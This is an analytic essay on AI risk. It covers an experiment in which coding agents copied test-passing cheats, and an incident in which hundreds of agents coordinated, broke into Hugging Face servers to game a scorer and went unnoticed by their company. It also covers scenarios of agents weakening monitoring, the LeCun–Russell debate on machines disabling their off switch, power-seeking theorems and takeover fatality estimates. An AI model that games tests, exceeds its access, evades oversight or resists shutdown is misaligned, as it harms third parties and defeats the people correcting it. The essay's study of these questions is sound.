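Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copied cheats. An accepted cheat looks like permission, which agents often gave as their reason for copying it. Permission alone had a large effect. When lone agents read a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty team record and no such sentence. A cheat also shows how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which may be why agents copied even rejected cheats.

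Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others were planted to be always honest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

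Cheating did not pass easily from one agent to its successor. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, only slightly above the 32%.

Models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In another study Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so Opus 5.5's result may not hold in other settings. All the experiments used programming problems with a single faulty test.

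### Why a habit is less than a plan

Agents in Vaid's experiments that copied a cheat did so to pass their own tests, and each would have gained just as much if no other agent had copied the cheat. Agents can copy each other without sharing a goal. A common plan requires them to agree on a goal, divide up the work and do things that help only if others do their part.

A plan against people also has to stay secret. Suppose each of 700 agents had a 1% chance of alerting a human, independently of the others. The chance that none of them did would be

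0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. In July no agent did. The likely reason is that their choices were not independent, since nearly all of them ran on the same model. If alerting people doesn't occur to a model once, it may not occur to it 700 times. Copies of one AI could therefore be much better at keeping a secret than 700 humans. The same similarity could protect people if the model had a strong habit of reporting trouble, because then nearly every copy would report it.

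The Hugging Face agents went further than Vaid's because they had a common plan. But their goal was unusually easy to share, since they all had the same kind of task and one good way to fool the scorer would have helped every one of them. Agents that wanted to take control from people would have to agree on a goal that nobody had given them. Vaid's results give little evidence about whether they would, because agents can copy a neighbour's code without agreeing on goals.

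### Expert assessments before and after

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February, five months before the break-in. It uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, an AI would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability. The report found early signs of the necessary abilities in current systems, but not at a high enough level for loss of control. The experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

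By that definition, people did not lose control in July, because they regained it within two weeks. The incident is still evidence about both conditions. The agents found unknown flaws in the systems of two companies, and hundreds of them used access they had reason to think was off limits. The incident is weaker evidence about whether agents can evade oversight, since OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests.

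Later assessments have not reversed the February finding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, repeats that current AI abilities are insufficient for a loss of control, though evidence of relevant abilities is growing. It cites the February report for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

In September a United Nations panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by Bengio, published a brief on the incident. The press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes him as saying that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel also uses a broader definition, under which people have lost control of an AI system if they cannot reliably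 direct, constrain or stop it. OpenAI's position in mid-July comes much closer to meeting this definition, because nobody can reliably stop something they haven't noticed. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

### A warning, or a security failure

The investigation alarmed Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his argument. Six months earlier, the cheating that researchers knew about involved single agents editing their tests or opening answer files. Compared with that, Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the July incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI ...".

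She thinks one more jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, and expects them to be capable of it within about six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the group. As staff handed over more of their work, the group might come to run the company, when governments and armies could depend on its systems. In her view, the July agents were not trying hard to be sneaky but easily could have been if they had been trying to fool people rather than a scorer, and the next group might not give such a clear warning.

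Cotra's percentage expresses her feeling about how quickly things are getting worse, and it cannot be checked against any scale. The remaining steps are also different in kind, since breaking into more servers would not make an army depend on an AI. The route to AI power she describes is close to Agent-5's in *AI 2027*. The July break-in showed that a group of agents can grow inside an AI company for days before the company's managers understand what is happening, and that route begins the same way.

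*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics of the industry instead blame many such events on lapses by the companies. OpenAI's own account contains plenty of evidence of careless security. In late May, a team there noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the tests, which they decided not to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared server, and the tests restarted three days later. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software its customers get.

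OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and it improved its monitors after the incident, with hindsight. The claim that people detected and stopped the attack is also only partly true. The attack had already died down considerably when Hugging Face locked the agents out, because the coordinators had stopped running for reasons that nobody has publicly explained. OpenAI took six more days to notice the agents in its own network.

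The UN panel accepts overlooked security as the default interpretation, but is more concerned that current training can give agents goals of their own. Poor security explains how the agents could get into Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them went in when their instructions directed them elsewhere, so better security would solve only part of the problem. If OpenAI's usual safeguards had cut the number of attackers a hundredfold, from 700 to seven, the remaining agents would have been much easier to watch. But a single agent found both the login details and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

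## Whether a capable AI would seek power: the 2019 exchange between LeCun and Russell

The Hugging Face agents broke into other people's computers mainly to do better on a test. Almost seven years earlier, some of the best-known AI researchers argued in public about whether a machine that didn't want power for its own sake might still seek it because it was useful.

The exchange began after Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, on 26 September 2019. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others answered in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

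### Horns, elephants and intelligence

Zador and LeCun think people link intelligence with dominance because our cleverer primate ancestors rose in rank and had more offspring. They argue that intelligence is only a means, like horns or sharp claws, and does not supply a goal. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, but AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

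Their best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Since males and females are presumably about equally clever, intelligence alone doesn't seem to produce an urge to dominate.

If natural selection creates such urges, though, AI systems that copied themselves and competed for resources might acquire them too. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls it strange that people who worry about AI give this possibility so little attention. A recent paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* does warn about "Evolvable AI". The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes its arguments, and he answers the question in the title of *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much". For now, people choose which AI models to copy, much as breeders choose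 which dogs to breed, and they have good reason to prefer obedient ones. They would lose that influence over any AI that could spread without their permission.

### Fetching the coffee

Russell replied by describing a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model that lists the situations a machine can be in, what it can do in each, where each action is likely to lead and what reward it brings. In his example, which did not involve urges, the machine's only reward is for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the machine has a button that switches off the human.

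Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the human switches the machine off 1% of the time. The machine gets 0.99 points on average if it leaves the human alone, and 1 point if it presses the button first. The best plan is therefore to press the button, even though nobody gave the machine a survival instinct or any dislike of humans.

LeCun said he understood this perfectly well but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Such a safeguard is easy to add in the coffee example. If pressing the button loses the machine 0.02 points, it would get only 0.98 by pressing it, so it leaves the human alone. LeCun compared leaving out such safeguards to building a car without brakes.

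Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such exceptions to list. With the penalty in place, the coffee machine might lock the human out of the kitchen instead, which carries no penalty. Its designers would then have to add a penalty for locking doors and think of whatever it might try next.

Zador thought attacking humans was an odd plan even for a machine that wanted to stay on. He argued that humans would retaliate, and that a machine too powerful to fear retaliation could protect itself in other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. He was right to object, because such a machine could gain decisive power without hurting anyone.

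LeCun also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Bengio suspected that the defending machines could also have badly chosen goals, and they would be armed. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers and would have authority only over other AI systems.

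### Where the two sides differed

Russell said people already build machines with the wrong goals all the time, and gave social media systems that maximise clicks as an example. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that a large company had put the wrong goal into a very powerful system, while LeCun saw it as an unremarkable case of people noticing a bad side effect and correcting it.

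LeCun then said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's goals and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that had bad goals, was powerful enough to threaten humanity and could not be corrected.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the goals right, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio also worried that more powerful systems would exploit mistakes in their goals more easily, do more damage and leave people less time to react.

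Facebook's experience is weaker evidence for LeCun's view than it looks, because the old system did nothing to stop engineers from changing its goal. A machine that could plan would have a reason to stop them. For example, the coffee-fetching machine would fetch less coffee if its owner switched it to fetching tea. Russell's argument therefore casts doubt on the ability to correct mistakes, which LeCun relies on.

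LeCun also objected that almost no AI system was autonomous. Companies trained their systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without pursuing any goal of their own. This was a fair description in 2019, but by 2026 AI agents were working towards a goal for days and changing their plans as they went.

A later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* says that "confusion hangs thick in the air" throughout the exchange. Russell showed that an AI with one particular goal, in one situation, would do best to disable a human, and LeCun showed that this isn't true of an AI with a slightly different goal, but neither said how common the dangerous kind of goal is.

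### One room or nine

Russell's argument was not new. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to improve itself, protect its goals from change, avoid harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so LeCun's appeal to safeguards is consistent with his argument. In 2012 Bostrom generalised the idea into instrumental convergence. He argued that some means are useful for many different goals, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

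A small example shows why this might be true. An agent must enter one of two rooms. The left room leads to one outcome, and the right room lets the agent choose among nine. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we give each of the ten outcomes a random value between 0 and 1.

Each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is in the room on the right nine times out of ten. An agent that can plan will therefore go right 90% of the time. On average, the single outcome on the left is worth 0.5, and the best of the nine on the right is worth 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. The agent goes right because nine outcomes are more likely than one to include something it wants, not because it values having options.

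Turner, Smith and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They measure the power a situation gives an agent by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. A dead end with one outcome scores 1/2, and a situation with two lasting options scores 2/3.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the options on the right include a copy of everything on the left, plus something more. For any goal that makes going left best, swapping the rewards of the left-hand outcomes with those of their copies produces a goal that makes going right best. So at least half of all goals, counted this way, favour the side with more options. This often applies when an agent can be shut down, because shutdown leaves it with no further options.

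*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the "at least half" bound to at least three-quarters in a toy example. It adds that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best for perhaps only one goal in a million.

These results assume an agent that always finds the best plan in a world with a finite number of situations. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to the behaviour that AI systems actually learn. A larger difficulty is that the theorem counts possible goals, and companies don't pick an AI's goals at random, so what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the goals an AI is given. The theorem's definition of power-seeking also includes very mild behaviour, such as Pac-Man staying alive.

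### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to find out how much of the idea holds without special assumptions about the agent's surroundings. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent that can only toss a coin between two outcomes has less power than one that can also pick either of them outright.

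Tarsney imagines an agent with random goals, meaning that it is no more likely to value one outcome than another. He assumes that it always chooses the option with the best average result by its own standards. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would even accept a small risk to get it.

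But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what a random agent would probably choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, while a boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each.

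To predict whether an agent will choose the veto or the boost, you need to know something about its goal. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the veto, which guarantees that it will, while the boost does so only 92% of the time. An agent that cares about a single outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome, compared with 11% under the veto.

Predicting whether an agent would seek power becomes much easier when it could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most of Tarsney's agents would be tempted to seek such power unless doing so had very large downsides or they were already doing very well. The theory is little help in predicting what an AI would do in a world where many parties keep one another in check.

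Whether an AI would try to gain decisive power therefore depends partly on whether it could. Its reason to try grows stronger as it comes closer to being able to succeed, so its good behaviour while it is weak is limited evidence of how it would behave later.

Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would take a serious risk to gain power. In the example with two rooms, suppose the agent has a chance *p* of ending up with nothing, worth 0, if it tries to enter the right room. The share of agents that would still try is

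(1 − *p*) × 0.9.

If the attempt fails half the time, 45% of agents would make it, compared with 9% if it fails nine times in ten. Even with millions of options on the right, these figures would rise only to about 50% and 10%. The risk of failure therefore deters many agents however large the prize, which is a good reason to make any attempt to seize power likely to fail.

### Useful, likely and catastrophic

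David Thorstad, who also doubts that self-improvement leads to runaway growth, thinks the usual argument for catastrophe leaves two gaps (Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). The first is between power being useful for many goals and many agents actually pursuing it. The second is between pursuing power and pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful but not think it worth the harm to humans. It could also be misaligned in a harmless way, such as caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea.

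In a more worrying example from Russell, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it at once for sensible moral reasons. He argues that systems trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge are much less likely to misunderstand their goals than the simple programs in the best-known experiments. One of those programs learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

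Thorstad's test is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, which makes the cancer example less likely. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do, because an AI can understand a rule without following it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Still, Thorstad is right that no known case of a misunderstood goal comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity.

### Why the scope of a goal matters

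All the agents in Turner's theorem are perfectly intelligent, in the sense that they always find the best plan. But options are valuable to an agent because it cares about what comes later, so the tendency towards more options can disappear if agents care only about the next step. In the example with two rooms, such an agent would care only about which room was nicer to stand in, and would go left as often as right.

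Whether a machine would seek power depends more on how broad its goals are than on how intelligent it is, because intelligence helps a machine gain power but doesn't give it a reason to seek it. A very clever machine that has to fetch one cup of coffee needs to survive for ten minutes. A machine that has to keep an office supplied with coffee forever has a use for spare parts, a power station and influence over the office's landlord, even if it is less clever.

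LeCun first replied to Russell that the machine would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. That is true if its goal is limited in time and size. Bales adds that a goal can also demand too much certainty. A machine that cares about tiny increases in its chance of success might take over the building to raise that chance from 99.9% to 99.99%.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) expect people to build AI systems with open-ended goals because they have strong incentives to do so. A company would rather have an AI that keeps improving its business than one that needs instructions every ten minutes. They also expect advanced systems to plan, because planning works for so many tasks. A system that plans can notice that power is useful.

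Another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, argues that extreme power is usually little more useful than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power does help with a goal that has no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, though not with one such as having fun tonight. They also think the drawbacks of seizing power would be small for a sufficiently superior AI, but this assumes that such an AI could take over at all.

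Another possibility is that training gives an AI many habits rather than a single goal. These habits would apply in different situations and compete with one another, as human habits often do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that habits can include seeking power if training rewarded it, but they accept that such an AI may be less drawn to extreme forms of power-seeking.

Bales calls it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broadly-scoped goals, and guesses that they won't seek power insatiably. Most tasks people give AI have an end. But Bales suggests that many AI systems could agree to seize control together and use it to pursue all their goals, even if each had only modest goals, provided that seizing control was easy enough.

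### When people use the power themselves

Zador and LeCun conclude in their article that even in the worst case robots would remain under human command, "and we will have only ourselves to blame". Bengio was less reassured. He asked in the comments how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release dangerous AI out of greed for power, and noted that this danger doesn't require superintelligence.

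William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this danger would probably come earlier than an AI takeover. An AI that acts alone has to acquire money, computers and helpers, whereas a president, general or chief executive already has them. A takeover with such a person's help should therefore be possible with less capable AI. If it succeeded, the people who had seized power would control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

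Even a dictator currently depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. Robots and AI systems that obeyed the dictator completely would remove this check. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe how someone could take over an automated army from inside, for example by planting secret instructions in its software. A company leading a fast-growing robot economy might even build its own army.

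This argument is convincing about the resources a takeover needs, but human plotters need AI that reliably obeys them and keeps their plot secret. An AI that is too unreliable to trust with an army may therefore be of little use for a coup.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the resulting trade-off. An AI more capable than humans may take power for itself if it is misaligned, but if it does what its controllers want, they may use it to take power. Many alignment methods make a model follow instructions more closely, which also helps people with bad intentions. Developers can use the same methods to replace a model's harmless goals with harmful ones.

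The trade-off also affects LeCun's main safeguard, which was to let people change a machine's goals whenever something went wrong. Anyone who can correct an AI can also redirect it. An AI that matches its owner's wishes today but doesn't follow later changes is less useful for a long plot, but more likely to become misaligned as those wishes change.

In principle, people could avoid the trade-off by aligning AI with the interests of everyone, so that it refused to help one group dominate the rest. But developers would have to choose to build such an AI, leave it that way, and decide when it should refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI instructed to obey both the American constitution and the president should do if the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. It would make many political decisions itself if it refused whenever it had a slight doubt, but a careful president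 could use it for a coup if it refused only when it was certain.

Some measures would reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend slowing the race between companies and countries, letting outsiders test powerful models before release, and making developers liable for harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that rival countries could agree in advance to share power, because most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having them all. Such a deal is possible only while nobody knows who will win, since the winner would have no reason to sign it afterwards.

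## Whether a dominant AI would kill, trade with or ignore humans

Once one side has won, it has no reason to agree to share power, whether it is a country or an AI. People disagree about what would happen to the eight billion humans on Earth if an AI gained decisive power and did not share human goals. The AI might kill them, trade with them or ignore them, which could also be fatal.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

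Some people expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because space holds so much more energy and raw material. The Sun shines in all directions, and Earth catches only the light that falls on a disc as wide as the planet. Earth's radius *r* is about 6,370 km and its distance *d* from the Sun is about 150 million km, so its share of the Sun's output is

π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*r* ÷ 2*d*)² = (6,370 ÷ 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

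or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. An AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leave a gap for Earth and lose only that much energy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that people don't give things away just because they can easily spare them. The luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion. A share of that fortune equal to Earth's share of the Sun's output is $77, but he will not send you $77. Earth would freeze if the AI left no gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach it. Leaving the gap would give the AI slightly less energy for its own goals, and it would get nothing in return unless it valued something on Earth that needs sunlight.

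A commenter objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Anyone who predicted he would spare something for others was right. But he chose the causes, and most strangers get nothing from him. The comparison therefore works well against the claim that people are safe because space is so large, which is all Yudkowsky meant it to refute. It doesn't show that an AI would have no wish to spare people.

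If an AI wanted to keep humans alive, it would need very little of the solar system's energy to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Paul Christiano thinks the side effects of rapid industrial growth are a much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun delivers about 170,000 to Earth. If an AI-run economy doubled that use every year, after about 13 years it would give off as much heat as Earth receives from the Sun, and Earth would become too hot for people well before then. To keep people alive, the AI would have to limit its industry on Earth or move it into space in time.

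### A very small amount of concern

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them as it gathered resources. In a long reply, Christiano objects mainly that even a very slight concern might be enough to save them. He guesses that by sparing people, the AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. Most of the loss would come from delay, perhaps a month, while it kept Earth fit to live on. For an AI that plans over a billion years, a month is less than a ten-billionth of the time.

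A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Humanity spends far more than that on many things, including protecting nature and honouring gods that most people don't believe in.

In the discussion of another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano explained why an AI might care about humans at all. Humans, the only comparable minds we know, came to care a little about weaker creatures without anyone designing them to. AI systems learn from human writing, and their makers reward them for treating people well. Christiano doesn't think this guarantees that an AI would care, but he sees no good argument for being nearly sure that it wouldn't care at all.

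Soares answers that getting an AI to care even slightly, in the right way, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Many kinds of concern would do people little good. An AI might grant everyone's wishes without helping them wish sensibly, so that only the most careful people came out alive and well. It might also prefer an improved version of humans to the existing ones. Soares compares this to people who preserve a wilderness but alter its animals so they no longer suffer. One participant loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens.

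Christiano replies that someone who wanted to help a weaker species, and could talk to it, would ask what it wanted, and would try something else if it didn't want to be killed or replaced. This is a good reply if the AI's concern is like ordinary human kindness. But an AI that had only learned to like human-like things might not think of asking.

A slight preference could also be a cruel one. Another participant asked why an AI that got a trillionth of its values from human kindness wouldn't get another trillionth from the human enjoyment of an enemy's suffering. Christiano accepts that an AI might care about people in ways they would hate, and disputes only that it would have no preference about them at all. But his argument that sparing people would take few resources then supports the pessimists too, because an AI with overwhelming power could harm people as easily as it could spare them.

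Soares's second reason why an indifferent AI would kill people is that humans who had built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano expects an advanced civilisation to need much less than a trillionth of its resources to make itself safe from people. Another participant adds that assigning several superintelligent police officers to every human would use few resources compared with feeding the humans. That seems right for an AI whose power is secure, but an AI that had only just won and still had weak spots would have more reason to kill.

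### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. It estimates that about half of all people would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. It considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more generally |
|---|---|---|
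| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if growth does not cause extinction | About a quarter of people on average, on the same condition |
| An AI that wants to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

If extinction doesn't happen, he expects about 35% of people to die. The overall average is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

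The estimate for industrial growth depends mainly on Christiano's argument. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care about people themselves, or expect a reward from others who do, such as aliens they meet later. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at 20%, which gives

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

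or about a 70% chance that the motive exists and works. He then adjusts this upwards a little, partly because the AIs might care a lot.

A slight motive could fail if the AI were impatient. An AI that wanted as much as possible within a year would lose a twelfth of its time by waiting a month. The motive could also fail if several AIs were racing each other, because any that slowed down for people's sake might lose its share to the rest. Or the AI might never act on it, as human organisations are bad at pursuing small aims that need few resources but are unrelated to their other work.

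An AI that meant to spare people in the end could still kill a great many while taking over. Suppose that killing a billion people would raise its chance of success from 98% to 99%. An AI that cared about people only enough to give up a billionth of its resources for them would not hold back, because it would lose 1% of what it could expect to gain, which is ten million times as much. Christiano also expects deaths from threats that weak AIs carry out to make people back down, and from wars between AIs in which a few days' lead could decide who gets most of the resources. Greenblatt adds failed takeover attempts, which might kill many people without giving any AI control. But an AI that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to kill fewer people.

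One reader of his notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and works from 68% to 12%. Disagreement about this number therefore affects the estimate more than almost anything else.

The same reader describes an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. It would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid that. But if a billion galaxies were within its reach, it would let everyone die rather than give up a billionth of its resources, because that would be a whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars.

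An AI can care about people to some extent and still refuse to spend a billionth of its resources on them. Christiano's argument is strongest for an AI that divides its resources among many aims, as people do, and much weaker for one that values each additional galaxy as much as the first.

The estimates also depend on what counts as dying. Greenblatt counts changing people drastically without their consent as killing them, but not scanning their brains and running them on computers if they agree. An AI that cared slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, and they would count as survivors whether or not they were free.

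Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and the numbers are uncertain. Someone in the discussion of Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then later lowered it to about 20%. Greenblatt's breakdown is more useful than his totals because it shows that several dangers would remain even if Christiano were right about AIs having slight concern for humans.

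### What comparative advantage guarantees

People might also survive by being worth trading with. Those who expect this often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
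| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so Sylvania has the comparative advantage in hot dogs.

Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries get the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

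Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that Sylvanians can live on what they earn. With trade, 45 hours of work gets them 30 hot dogs in buns, or one for every hour and a half. Someone who needs three a day has to work four and a half hours a day. If Sylvania were a hundred times slower at both goods, it would still have the comparative advantage in hot dogs, and the same swap would still save both countries work. But three hot dogs in buns a day would then take 450 hours of work, so the Sylvanians would starve despite the trade.

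Something like this happened to horses when cars arrived. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer always worth the price of its hay. The horse population fell dramatically, though people kept some horses because they liked them.

The argument from comparative advantage also compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Suppose an AI makes a profit of $5 a day from trading with a family and could make $8 a day by covering their farm with solar panels. Taking the farm is more profitable, unless the family can make taking it cost the AI more than $3 a day. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could often gain more from taking the land than from trading with the people living on it.

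The same problem applies to buying sunlight from an AI. People would have to use the light to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make with the same light. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and use the material to build better trading partners, or machines it wouldn't have to pay.

Matthew Barnett objected that none of this shows that an AI wouldn't trade. People would fight hard against being taken apart, and the AI would have to weigh what it would lose in that fight against the value of a few atoms. He is right that Yudkowsky refutes only the claim that an AI would be guaranteed to trade. But Barnett's reply relies on people being able to seriously hurt an AI that stole from them, and by definition they could not do much to hurt one with decisive power.

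### Why people don't trade with ants

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to the hope that AIs will trade with people. Grace (2023) thinks the reply is wrong about why we don't, because ants could do useful work for us. They could clean pipes, dig tunnels, chase off other insects and look for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She estimates that for $5 a day ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

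She argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. If we could, we might offer them honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the kitchen, and both sides would be better off. An AI will be able to talk to people, and they could agree to move out of its way without understanding its cleverest ideas.

Grace admits that the comparison with ants also fails because ants can do many things that humans can't, while AIs may eventually be able to do everything that people do. She thinks AIs need not reach that point as soon as they become powerful, so people might keep some odd jobs for a while.

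Her essay answers the ant slogan well, but horses are a harder case for her. People could tell horses what to do and gave them hay and stables in return for work, but this protected horses only while there was work for them. People dealing with a dominant AI would have one advantage over horses, since they can threaten and bargain as well as work. In her example, ants make this kind of bargain by agreeing to leave the kitchen, but people would accept it only because killing the ants takes effort.

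### Legal rights as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights so that trade becomes more attractive than fighting. They write about moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict.

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a strong reason to switch it off. An AI that can plan will expect this and has a reason to attack first. People who expect that have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein think this would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

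The following scores illustrate the problem, with the people's score first:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

People score higher by attacking, whatever the AI does. They get 5 instead of 3 if it keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. The AI reasons the same way, so both sides attack and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the peace.

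Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either, since people couldn't convincingly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

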